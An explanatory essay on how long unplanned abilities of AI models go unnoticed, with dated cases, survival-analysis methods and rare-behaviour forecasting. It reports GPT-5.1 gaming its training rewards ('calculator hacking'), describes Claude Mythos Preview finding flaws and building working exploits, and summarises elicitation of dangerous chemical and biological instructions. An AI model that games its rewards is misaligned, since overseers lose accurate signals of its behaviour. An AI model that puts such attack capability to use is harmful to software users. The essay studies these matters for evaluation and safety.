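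The delays for neglected papers run from publication, when the scientist discloses the finding, until other scientists take up the work, which is later than any of the five dates. Some of the papers were neglected until someone had a use for them. One from 1977, about a conflict in a small group, went almost unnoticed for 30 years until researchers who study networks needed a standard test case.

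An earlier analysis suggests that most good papers do not wait long. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, recount that Wolfgang Glänzel, Eugene Garfield and others examined half a million papers from 1980 and concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. This is partly circular if the evidence that a paper is significant is that people cited it. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, quotes van Raan as saying that most ignored papers will stay ignored because they are not interesting. That is probably true, but nobody has reread millions of them to check. (Garfield's own 1980 paper on delayed recognition had received only ten citations from other people by 2004.)

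| Sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,436 flaws in open-source code | Presence | Repair, soon after disclosure | 3.0 years | A tenth under 0.5 years, a tenth over 9.6 |
| 127 exploits known to a private group | Recognition | Disclosure to the public | 5.1 years | Middle half from 1.5 to 9.5 years |
| 71 medicines with a later safety event | Approval, in place of presence | Disclosure | 4.2 years | Middle half from 2.5 to 6.0 years |
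| 15 most extreme neglected papers | Disclosure | Uptake by other scientists | 67 years | 46 to 101 years |

### Why the averages come out too short

A list of discoveries leaves out everything still undiscovered, and the longest delays are the most likely to be missing. Suppose that 1,000 hidden abilities all begin on the same day, and that their delays before discovery follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 years. The share found after T years is 1 − e^(−T/10), so after five years people have found about 393 abilities, with an average delay of about 2.3 years. Anyone who had only the list of discoveries would put the average delay at 2.3 years instead of 10, because the list omits the 607 abilities that are still hidden.

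If the true mean delay is m, the average delay among the abilities found by year T is m − T/(e^(T/m) − 1). The table gives this average for five years of watching.

| True mean delay | Share found in five years | Average delay of those found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 81% | 1.8 years |
| 10 years | 39% | 2.3 years |
| 30 years | 15% | 2.4 years |
| 100 years | 5% | 2.5 years |

The average in the last column hardly changes because it mostly reflects the length of the observation period. The share found is much more informative, but calculating it requires knowing the total number of abilities. The bias is worse if the abilities appear at different times, as they do when companies keep releasing models. If the starting dates were spread evenly over the five years, a true mean of 10 years would produce an observed average of only 1.5 years.

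The same bias probably affects the real samples. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study of medicines with 25 years of follow-up, in which half of the new boxed warnings appeared within seven years. Downing and colleagues followed medicines for about half as long and found a median of 4.2 years. The two studies counted different events, so the comparison is rough, but the shorter follow-up gave the shorter median, as expected. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that recent papers have had less time to be neglected and then rediscovered, and the newest of their 15 extreme cases dates from 1958.

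A flaw can't be older than the code it is in, and in the software sample the average lifetime of fixed flaws rose by about 43 days each year, roughly in step with the age of the code. Alexopoulos and colleagues think this is most likely because programmers keep adding flaws about as fast as they fix them, or faster. A rising average doesn't mean that people have become worse at finding flaws, because a better searcher can also raise it by finding very old flaws that everyone else had missed, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has since done.

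### How to count what nobody has found

Medical researchers have a similar problem when some of their patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use survival analysis, which counts each patient for as long as that patient was under observation. The most common version, the Kaplan–Meier method, recalculates the surviving share at every death. Suppose a company knows of ten secret flaws. When the first becomes public, 90% are still secret. The records for two others then end, so those two drop out of later calculations and seven remain under observation. If one of the seven becomes public, the share still secret is 90% × 6/7, or about 77%.

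The method needs a list that includes the undiscovered cases, with a starting date and a last-checked date for each. RAND had such a list because the private group knew which flaws it had kept secret, so its median of 5.07 years allows for the flaws that were still secret. Its mean of 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8) is less certain, because some flaws had not become public by the end of the study and Ablon and Bogart had to assume an exponential distribution to extend the curve. They also left out 13 exploits for products that nobody maintained any more, because survival analysis assumes that every case will eventually end.

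Downing and colleagues also had a complete list of medicines, and estimated that 30.8% have a safety event within ten years. If every medicine had a serious hidden harm and the chance of finding it stayed constant, the median delay would be about 19 years instead of 4.2. The timing of the events suggests that 19 years is too long. At a constant rate, the last quarter of the first events would have begun around year eight, but in the sample it began at year six. Discoveries seem to have slowed, and many of the remaining medicines may have no comparable harm to find.

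Nobody has a list of undiscovered software flaws, but a truncation correction can help account for them. It uses the starting date of each discovered flaw and the latest date it could have entered the sample, and it gives more weight to long delays, which the sample is more likely to miss. The correction requires an assumption about what happens beyond the observation period, and if that period is short, it also requires a lot of data. In the five-year example, it would take about 240 discoveries to distinguish a true mean of 10 years from one of 100 with reasonable confidence, even if the delays really were exponential.

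### Which sample is most like AI models

Software flaws are the closest match to unplanned AI capabilities, and Chromium is probably the closest of the 11 projects. It is the basis of Google Chrome, so it has an enormous number of users. Anyone can test it at home for almost nothing, Google pays outsiders who report flaws, and new versions come out every few weeks. The median lifetime of its flaws was 585 days, or about 19 months. Some of the difference from older projects may be because Chromium's code is younger and hasn't had time to produce very long delays.

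Medicines, like AI models, are tested on a fairly small scale before very wide use. They are a poor match in other ways, because a proper trial of a suspected side effect takes many patients and often years, and a medicine can stay on sale for decades, which leaves time for slow discoveries. New uses for existing medicines, which practising doctors sometimes find, would be more like unplanned abilities than side effects are, but the samples include only harms. Papers are the worst match, because most have few readers and a scientist gains little by reviving someone else's forgotten work. They may still be a fair guide to abilities that nobody has a use for yet.

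AI abilities might be noticed sooner than Chromium's flaws because people give language models all sorts of tasks in ordinary words, and any of these might reveal a new ability. People browsing the web are not looking for flaws and rarely run into one they would recognise. But security researchers know what kinds of mistake to look for, can read the source code, and are often alerted to a flaw by a crash, whereas an unexpected ability doesn't make a model crash. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more, so the 19-month figure is a starting point for a guess and could easily be several times too long or too short.

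AI models are also replaced quickly, which further complicates the comparison. If the delays for a model's abilities were exponentially distributed with Chromium's mean of 758 days, people would recognise only about a fifth of the abilities in the first six months, by which time the developer might well have released a successor. The successor will often have the same abilities, much as a new version of a browser contains old code, so whoever first recognises one may think it is new. The delay should be counted from the first model that had the ability, because counting from the successor's release would understate it.

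RAND's sample is a better guide to abilities that someone has found and is secretly profiting from. The median delay in that sample was five years, and an ability could stay secret that long through several generations of models.

### What data would give a proper estimate

A proper estimate for AI models has to include abilities that nobody has recognised, which requires searching for them in old models. An auditor could draw 500 tasks at random from a wide range of jobs and hobbies, regardless of what models are already known to do. The developer would then run the tasks on archived models from the past few years, using the best current elicitation methods. The date of the oldest model that can do a task is when the ability first appeared, or at least the latest date by which it must have appeared.

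The auditor would next remove the abilities that the developer had trained for or predicted, which requires access to training records and internal forecasts. For each remaining ability, the auditor would search company documents and public posts for the earliest sign that someone had recognised it. If there were none, the ability would count as unrecognised up to the day of the audit. These data would be enough for a Kaplan–Meier estimate. Knowing how many people used each model and when the developer withdrew it would also help, because a year of heavy use offers far more chances of discovery than a year in storage.

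A list of tasks can contain only what somebody thought to include. To estimate what it misses, two teams can explore the same model separately and compare their findings. If one team finds 40 unplanned abilities, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the teams have found 58, so about 42 remain. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It will probably underestimate the number of abilities, because both teams will tend to find the ones that are easy to find.

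Outsiders could start with models whose weights are public, since they can still download and run many of the old versions. They would have more trouble working out which abilities were unplanned, because the developers of these models have rarely published all of the training data.

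## How late the abilities of AI models have been noticed so far

Without an audit of old models, the evidence consists of individual cases, mostly dated from social media posts, blogs and papers. Developers seldom publish the date training ended, so most delays are measured from release and are minimum estimates. The first known display of an ability also nearly always has the same date as its first observation, because an output that nobody looked at leaves no public trace.

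### GPT-3's first summer

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020 and began letting outsiders use the model on 11 June. The paper's title, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, refers to GPT-3's ability to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. According to Bowman, OpenAI seems to have discovered only after training that GPT-3 could do this on practical tasks.

In the conversation *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), Dario Amodei recalls that in 2019 he gave GPT-2 five English sentences with their French translations. It then translated a sixth, very badly. Some people just thought the model was poor at translation, but Amodei and his colleagues thought this ability would improve with scale. So OpenAI probably expected GPT-3 to learn from examples, and discovered after training how well it could do so.

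GPT-3's ability to write simple Python surprised Amodei. Nobody at OpenAI had worked on that ability, and he estimates that Python made up 0.1% to 1% of the text the company had scraped from the web.

OpenAI learned about GPT-3's web coding from a user's tweet. The user was probably Sharif Shameem, who, according to Gwern, discovered that GPT-3 could turn a plain description of a page into working code. Shameem posted the tweet on 13 July 2020, 32 days after outsiders got access to the model.

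### Reasoning in steps

GPT-3 usually failed at multiplication when it had to answer at once. In July 2020, according to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*, early users and players of AI Dungeon found they could get around this by setting up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time. Gwern explains the benefit with a simple model in which every step has to be right. If each step has a 90% chance of success, a five-step problem comes out right 59% of the time. If writing the steps out raises that chance to 99%, the problem comes out right 95% of the time.

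The LessWrong post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* describes a similar experiment by an AI Dungeon player. The player led GPT-3 to split the job of adding up a list of numbers into picking out the next number and keeping a running total. A separate copy of the model then did each part. This worked, although GPT-3 struggled with large sums and never quite managed to carry digits.

Readers had good reasons for doubt. One pasted in the same opening question and got a useless answer. Another pointed out that the person writing the prompts was doing some of the work, and that this would tend to be hardest to see in the most impressive examples. The player admitted almost giving up several times. A comment added years later links to an April 2026 article in The Atlantic about the discovery.

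Academic papers took longer to report that models can do better when they write out their working. On 30 November 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues reported that a Google model evaluated polynomials correctly about 20% of the time when it did this, up from about 9%. Jason Wei and colleagues, also at Google, published a similar finding on 28 January 2022. In a later version of their paper, PaLM's score on a set of school maths problems rose from 18% to 57% when it was given eight worked examples that included the reasoning.

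In May 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that a model could reason step by step without worked examples in its prompt. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a set of grade-school math problems.

Kojima and colleagues measured these gains on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 with a lot of further training that OpenAI had released only ten weeks earlier, on 15 March 2022. The gains therefore don't show that people overlooked an improvement this large for the two years after GPT-3's release. With the original GPT-3, the same sentence raised the score on the first set of problems from about 3% to just under 20%.

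The 2020 model therefore had a weaker form of the ability, and hobbyists recognised it three to seven weeks after the release. Most academics took about a year and a half. Bowman's estimate of several months relies on the academic papers, though a footnote points to Gwern for earlier, unpublished reports. The hobbyists shared their findings openly, but a forum post about a fantasy game was easy to miss. It was also hard to check, as the failed attempt to reproduce the result shows.

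### Chess

On 18 September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text instead of chatting. Within about a day Grant Slatton, a programmer, reported that it played chess at a rating of around 1800, the level of a strong club player. Slatton had previously concluded that GPT models could not play chess. The earlier tests had used chat models, whereas the new model only had to continue the written record of a game.

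Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist in France, then tested the model against chess programs and estimated its rating at about 1750. It was unreliable, though, making an illegal move in 16% of the games.

The chess ability may not have been entirely unplanned. In a paper on another subject that December, OpenAI researchers mentioned that GPT-4's training data included chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher. If the company chose data for GPT-3.5 in the same way, someone there at least wanted the model to train on good chess games. The one-day delay is also a minimum, because an older GPT-3.5 model may have played just as well when given a game record to continue.

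### Video models that solve mazes

Google DeepMind's Veo 3 makes short videos from a text instruction and an optional starting image. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it on 62 visual tasks nobody had trained it to do, such as outlining objects, completing symmetrical patterns and moving a red dot through a maze. They ran each task 12 times and treated any success as a sign that the model had the ability. They then measured seven tasks more carefully.

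In the smallest mazes, Veo 3 found a valid route within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. If all the mazes were equally hard, the success rate on a single attempt would be about 14% for Veo 3 and 1.5% for Veo 2. Someone who gave Veo 2 only one attempt at one maze would almost certainly have concluded that it could not solve mazes.

The wording of the request mattered too. On the symmetry task, the best prompt beat the worst by 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random patterns. Veo also separated objects better when the prompt asked for a green background instead of a white one, possibly because its training data included so many green screens.

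Some of the successes may have come from a language model that the service uses to rewrite each prompt before making the video. Wiedemer and colleagues think it probably solved the Sudoku puzzles, but they found that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry task or a robot navigation task from the image. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025), a follow-up a month later, found some potential in Veo 3, but also failures when the relevant objects were small, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter.

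Google announced Veo 3 in May 2025 and released it in July. The paper came out in September, so the delay was at most four months, and the people who noticed worked for Google. But Veo 2, which dates from December 2024, already had a weak form of the maze skill, so the delay was nine months if counted from then.

### Where a photograph was taken

In mid-April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a model that can examine and crop images while it reasons. By 18 April, *o3 model goes viral for spotting real-world locations* (Gülen, 2025) had reported a craze for using it to work out where photographs were taken. One of OpenAI's own launch examples seems to have started the craze, according to Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos*.

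The journalist Kelsey Piper drew more attention to the skill later that month. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* reports that o3 correctly identified a beach in Monterey, California, from a picture Piper gave it. *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Willison, 2025) describes another test, in which o3 narrowly beat a master-level player of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from street photographs. o3 had the better guess in only two of the five rounds, but its margins in those were large enough to win the match. The player also planted false coordinates in some image files, and o3 detected that they didn't fit the scenery.

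A year later, Goedecke wrote in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* that o3 had been out for two weeks before anyone noticed how good it was at working out where photos were taken. Gülen's article shows that it took about two days. People evidently misremember how long an ability went unnoticed, as well as the ability itself.

Two days is probably also the wrong figure because o3 may not have been the first model with this ability. Manual do Usuário reports that TechCrunch found o3 was not much better at locating photographs than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. If so, the ability had been available for about 11 months. Some people may have known about it for part of that time, since Gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory*, a list of writing on the subject, includes a post praising the same skill in GPT-4.5, which came out before o3.

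### Who wrote this?

Piper runs a set of private tests on each new model. In one, she pastes in her own unpublished writing and asks who the author is. Earlier models had generally given flattering wrong answers. On 17 April 2026, according to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), she announced that Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7 had answered correctly.

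Piper describes her own tests in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Opus 4.7 named her as the author of 125 words from a draft about a television series, while ChatGPT and Gemini each guessed a different well-known political writer. Opus 4.7 also identified her from a school progress report, a film review and part of a fantasy novel, though the novel took about 500 words. To check that the model was not using her account details, she had a friend run the tests on another computer and repeated them through the API. The model failed to identify friends who had published little under their own names, but it sometimes guessed other members of their social circle.

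One reader suggested that the model might simply have learned to say "Kelsey Piper" whenever someone plays this guessing game, because Piper has often written about it. For another reader, the model kept naming writers listed in that reader's own settings, and it named Piper only after the reader deleted the list. These objections were sensible because the test relied so heavily on one person. The next day, *Claude knows who you are* (Stevens, 2026) reported the same result for a writer with a far smaller following.

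Much better evidence came on 1 December from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They used 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 people had written for a machine learning conference in 2020 and that had never been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time without being given a list of candidates. Its accuracy was 76% for reviewers whose names it rated as very familiar and zero for those it rated as completely unfamiliar.

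Piper's test dates the ability unusually well because she had run it a week earlier on the previous model, Opus 4.6, which attributed the same film review to someone else. The ability to identify a writer as prolific as Piper does seem to have been new.

An earlier, cruder form of the ability to identify authors from their writing existed in the base model of GPT-4, the version before OpenAI trained it to be an assistant. Researchers with special access to the base model had noticed it guessing who they were. In early 2024, a researcher who writes as janus measured this by giving the model two new forum comments and recording the probability it assigned to each possible author. It gave about 92% to Gwern for Gwern's comment, but only 6% to the right person for the other. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, so the ability went unnoticed for up to 18 months. It took another two years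 to become widely known.

Desai and colleagues also show that a tester could easily have missed this ability. On a small group of Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 had only slight knowledge of, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to around 40% at the highest. The model gave no answer about a quarter of the time when they sent Reddit comments through Anthropic's coding tool, compared with about 1% of the time through the plain programming interface.

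They also found that the best models can now tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text about as well as specialised detectors can. Older studies had dismissed asking a chatbot, and they were right about the chatbots of the time. In 2024, GPT-4o correctly judged the source of the wording 55% of the time and the source of the ideas 54% of the time. In May 2026, people mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude whether AI had written a story the magazine had published. By September, the company Vals AI had found that the newest models were competitive with commercial detectors. The ability grew gradually, so there is no clear date when it first appeared, but people still believed a negative result that had been accurate only for older models.

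### Claude Mythos Preview

The most consequential case is Claude Mythos Preview's skill at computer security, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of testing, in which the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. It could also turn flaws into working attacks. Engineers with no security training started it in the evening and had a working attack the next morning.

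Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. Carlini and colleagues say the skills "emerged as a downstream consequence" of general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Jack Clark has said the company came to expect such skills, so although they were unplanned in training, they were not a complete surprise.

Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws may have been mostly new. The previous model, Opus 4.6, was already good at finding flaws, and Firefox's developers had confirmed all 112 that it reported. But in several hundred attempts to turn known Firefox flaws into working attacks, it succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Another test scored, from one to five, how serious a failure each model could cause in about a thousand open-source projects. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never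 went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level five on ten targets.

Britain's AI Security Institute saw a smaller jump. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 averaged 16. On expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI calls this a step up at a time when AI models were already improving rapidly. (The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the model.)

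Anthropic made its announcement after roughly a month of testing, so it noticed the model's ability within about a month of starting the tests. Disclosing the flaws the model found to everyone affected will take much longer. At the time of the announcement, over 99% of them were still unfixed, and Anthropic was having people check the most serious reports before sending them on.

### What cheaper models could already do

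AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair security flaws, soon disputed that only Mythos Preview had these skills. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws from Anthropic's announcement, cut out the relevant code and showed it to small, cheap models, most with public weights. All eight models spotted a serious 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest used only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

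The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One of the eight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole problem and proposed the right fix. Another worked out part of it, and one labeled the code secure. But GPT-OSS-120b failed a much simpler exercise that the smallest model passed, so the ranking of models on one security task does little to predict their ranking on another.

Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, concludes that "the moat is the system, not the model". AISLE benefits from this conclusion because it sells its skill at building such systems around other companies' models. Anthropic, in turn, benefits if its model looks exceptional. Fort published the models' full answers, which makes the test easier to trust than the conclusion.

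The models had a much easier task than searching a whole program, because they were given one function and, in some cases, told what kind of error to consider. Finding the right piece of code is arguably most of the job. Fort concedes this and describes the results as an upper bound on what the models would do alone, but replies that a good search system would supply the same kind of context. This reply has some merit, because Anthropic's software also narrowed the search for Mythos Preview. It had the model rank the files by how likely they were to contain flaws, then set a separate copy to work on each one. But a file is much larger than a function, and Anthropic's instructions contained no hint about the error.

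False reports are a bigger problem for Fort's argument. After a reader raised the point, Fort showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. They wrongly reported that it was still vulnerable in 12 of the 18 runs, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A model that calls nearly all code vulnerable will flag real flaws too, whether or not it can recognise them. If a program had 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, a model that wrongly flagged 5% of the others would produce about 500 false reports along with the true one, and someone would have to check them all.

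So how much ability had people overlooked in the earlier models? The answer differs for each part of the work:

- **Analysing suspicious code.** GPT-OSS-120b came out in August 2025, so a cheap model could have explained the OpenBSD flaw at least eight months before Anthropic's announcement, if someone had shown it the right lines.
- **Searching whole programs.** AISLE says it has run its system on real software since mid-2025, and lists more than 180 confirmed flaws, including 15 in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Specialists had therefore recognised this ability well before the public heard about Mythos Preview.
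- **Building attacks.** Opus 4.6 nearly always failed, and Fort did not test whether the small models could build a working attack. They discussed the problem sensibly, but none reproduced the inventive step in Mythos Preview's FreeBSD attack.

People had therefore overlooked mainly the models' ability to find flaws, and most of those people were outside the security business. Researchers could learn more by running Anthropic's search software with 2025 models on complete programs, without hints, and counting the false reports as well as the flaws. Opus 4.6's two successes in several hundred attempts also matter, because a computer can check whether an attack works.

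### Abilities announced by mistake

In April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* said that a Google model had taught itself Bengali, which it had not been trained to know. James Manyika, a Google executive, said on the programme that the model could translate all of Bengali after very little prompting in the language. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell soon pointed out that Google's own paper on PaLM listed Bengali among the training data. Bengali made up 0.026% of PaLM's 780 billion training tokens, or about 200 million tokens.

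Google replied that it had trained the model to complete sentences in Bengali, but not to translate. That is a fair distinction, and translation may well count as an unplanned ability. But GPT-2 had already shown a crude ability to translate in 2019, and the story was famous because of its false claim that the model had not been trained on Bengali.

Two months later, researchers reported that GPT-4 could answer every question in a test based on MIT's mathematics and computing courses. Within days, three MIT students found that some of the questions could not be answered from the information given, and that the researchers had let GPT-4 keep trying until its answer matched the official one. GPT-4 did not have the reported ability, and the researchers withdrew the paper.

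Outsiders found both errors quickly because they could read the training statistics or the test questions. Developers now publish much less about their training data, so a claim like the one about Bengali would be harder to check.

### The delays side by side

The table gives the dates for the model in which people noticed each ability. Display and observation share a column.

| Ability and model | Present by | Displayed and observed | Recognised | Disclosed | Who recognised it | Noticing delay |
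|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples, GPT-3 | Unpublished | Before 28 May 2020 | Before 28 May 2020 | 28 May 2020 | OpenAI staff | Unknown |
| Building web pages, GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | By 13 July 2020 | 13 July 2020 | 13 July 2020 | Probably Sharif Shameem, a user | 32 days |
| Reasoning in steps, GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | July 2020 | July 2020 | July 2020 | Hobbyists | 3 to 7 weeks |
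| Reasoning in steps after one sentence, text-davinci-002 | 15 March 2022 | By 24 May 2022 | By 24 May 2022 | 24 May 2022 | Academic researchers | Up to 10 weeks |
| Naming authors, GPT-4 base model | August 2022 | By early 2024 | By early 2024 | Early 2024 | Researchers with special access | Up to 18 months |
| Chess, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 18 September 2023 | Within about a day | Within about a day | Within about a day | Grant Slatton, a user | About a day |
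| Locating photographs, o3 | Mid-April 2025 | By 18 April 2025 | By 18 April 2025 | By 18 April 2025 | Users | About 2 days |
| Solving visual tasks, Veo 3 | May 2025 | By September 2025 | By September 2025 | September 2025 | Google DeepMind researchers | Up to 4 months |
| Building attacks, Mythos Preview | About March 2026 | March or April 2026 | By 7 April 2026 | From 7 April 2026 | Anthropic staff | Up to a month |
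| Naming authors, Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | By 17 April 2026 | 17 April 2026 | 17 April 2026 | Kelsey Piper, a journalist | Days |

The nine known delays in noticing an AI model's ability range from about a day to about 18 months, with a median of about a month. This median is far shorter than the 19 months that a typical flaw in Chromium goes unnoticed. Some of the difference is probably real, because many people try odd tasks on a new model in its first week.

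The length of the delay also depends partly on which model is counted as the first to have the ability. If the delay is counted from the oldest model known to have a useful part of the ability, it rises from two days to about 11 months for locating photographs, and from four months to nine for solving visual tasks. The dates are most trustworthy for Piper's test and for the attacks built by Mythos Preview, because in both cases someone had run the same test on the previous model, which failed or nearly failed.

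The known cases are also biased towards quick discoveries. People test new models eagerly and post dated results, and journalists report what they find. Someone who discovers in 2026 that a model from 2023 could do something remarkable has a smaller audience, and may not be able to run the old model to prove it. The known cases also leave out discoveries that users or companies kept private, and abilities that nobody has noticed yet. Even a complete list could not include a delay of more than six and a half years, because GPT-3 is no older than that.

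## Whether wide use brings abilities to light, and who sees them first

People outside the developer recognised seven of the ten abilities in the dated record, so wide use does reveal some abilities. How quickly this happens depends on how often a model displays an ability and how often someone who sees it understands it and tells others. People now use language models so much that even a very rare ability should be displayed within hours, but recognition can take much longer.

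### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose people have N exchanges with a model each day. Let p be the chance that any one exchange displays a certain ability, and q the chance that someone recognises a display and reports it. Each exchange then produces a report with probability pq, so the first report takes 1/(pq) exchanges on average, or 1/(Npq) days.

Language models answer billions of queries a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). Suppose a model answers one billion queries a day (N), one query in 100 million brings out a particular ability (p), and one display of the ability in 1,000 is reported (q). The model then displays the ability ten times a day, and the first display comes after about two and a half hours on average. The first report takes 100 days on average, and the model would display the ability about 1,000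 times in that period. Because the waits follow an exponential distribution, the median wait for a report is 100 × ln 2, or about 69 days, and one such ability in ten would go unreported for more than 230 days.

| Situation | Exchanges a day | Chance of a display | Chance of recognition and report | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 100 days |
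| An ability that is hard to miss | 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 | 1 day |
| A rarer ability | 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 years |
| A less popular model | 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 27 years |

The chance of a display is how often people ask for something that needs the ability, multiplied by how often the model then succeeds. One in 100 million could mean that one exchange in a million calls for the ability and the model manages it 1% of the time. Of every 100 people who ask, 99 will see a failure. The one who sees a success will probably try again, see a failure, and put the success down to luck. Unreliability therefore delays reports by lowering both p and q.

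### What a clean test leaves open

A developer who tries 10,000 varied prompts and sees no sign of an ability can be 95% confident that the chance of a prompt displaying it is below 3 in 10,000. With a billion exchanges a day, that still allows up to 300,000 displays a day. The bound comes from what statisticians call the rule of three. If each prompt has a chance p of displaying the ability, the chance of seeing no displays in n prompts is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

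The developer would need about 300 million prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing the ability in the example even once. But someone who already suspected the ability could ask for it directly. If the model succeeds at 1% of direct requests, they would have the same chance with 300 prompts, a millionth as many.

The rule of three also assumes that the test prompts are a fair sample of what users will ask. OpenAI has tried to get a more representative sample by replaying old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took people's conversations with earlier models, removed identifying details, and had a newer model write the next reply. Software then searched the replies for misbehaviour that nobody had listed beforehand. The team found that this method would have revealed "calculator hacking", a way GPT-5.1 gamed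 its training rewards, before that model's release.

The method is still unreliable for rare behaviour. For GPT-5.4 it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They set their threshold for detecting new misbehaviour at about 0.003% of replies, which would be 30,000 replies a day at a billion exchanges a day. Replaying old messages may also miss new abilities, because users wrote those messages for an older model and people probably don't often ask for things they think a model can't do.

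### Where the formula goes wrong

Nobody knows p or q for an ability that nobody has recognised, and using an average guess for them can badly understate the wait. Suppose the chance of a display is equally likely to be one in 10 million, one in 100 million or one in a billion. With the other figures unchanged, the mean waits are 10, 100 and 1,000 days, which average 370. Averaging the three chances first and then using the formula gives only 27 days.

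A capability will stay unnoticed for as long as nobody uses a prompt that reveals it. More users make discovery more likely only if some of them ask for different things, and huge numbers of people ask for help with the same kinds of emails and homework.

The formula also treats each display as an independent chance of a report, although people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 90% chance that everyone who sees an ability will mistake it for memorised text, and a 10% chance that one viewer in 100 will recognise it. The average q is still one in 1,000, so the formula still gives 100 days. But there is a 90% chance that no report ever comes, and otherwise the mean wait is 10 days.

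The people who see an ability displayed may also be unable to judge it. A model might correctly date old letters from their spelling for thousands of students who can't tell that the dates are right. A historian would notice after a few letters, but historians may not be using the model for this. Many outputs also go from one program to another without anyone reading them.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

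The rule of three uses only the fact that a test found nothing, but some failed prompts come much closer to success than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each prompt's "elicitation probability", the probability that it would produce a particular output, even if it had not done so yet. They looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as they tried more prompts.

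For example, the best prompt out of 100 might work one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the best out of 1,000 might work one time in ten thousand (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts, the best of 10,000 should work about one time in 460, and the best of 100,000 about one time in 60. A tester who had tried 1,000 prompts without success could therefore predict regular successes in wider use. If P is the elicitation probability, the score −ln(−ln P) rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test.

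Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, they were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. That is accurate enough to be useful, since the alternative is often to assume that a behaviour nobody has seen will not happen. But they drew both sets of prompts from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask as they learn what a model can do.

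Someone has to name the output before measuring its probability, so the method is most useful when a tester suspects an ability but isn't sure of it. A tester who wondered whether a model could break a cipher could measure how close it came to the right answer, instead of giving up after a few failures.

Measuring such small probabilities by brute force takes many samples. Angell and colleagues instead altered a model's internal activity to make the rare output more common. They sampled from the altered model and weighted each output by the ratio of its probability in the original model to its probability in the altered one. This gave about the same estimates as brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

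### Borrowing from the study of species

The Good–Turing rule estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, such as an insect species that ecologists haven't trapped yet. The estimate is the share of observations that belong to a kind seen exactly once. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the rule to language models. If testers log 1,000 displays of unplanned abilities and 40 of those abilities appear only once, the chance that the next display will be something new is about 4%. Rare finds provide almost all the information about what is still missing, as Böhme (2018) argued for software testing in *STADS*, so seeing a model translate French for the ten-thousandth time adds almost nothing.

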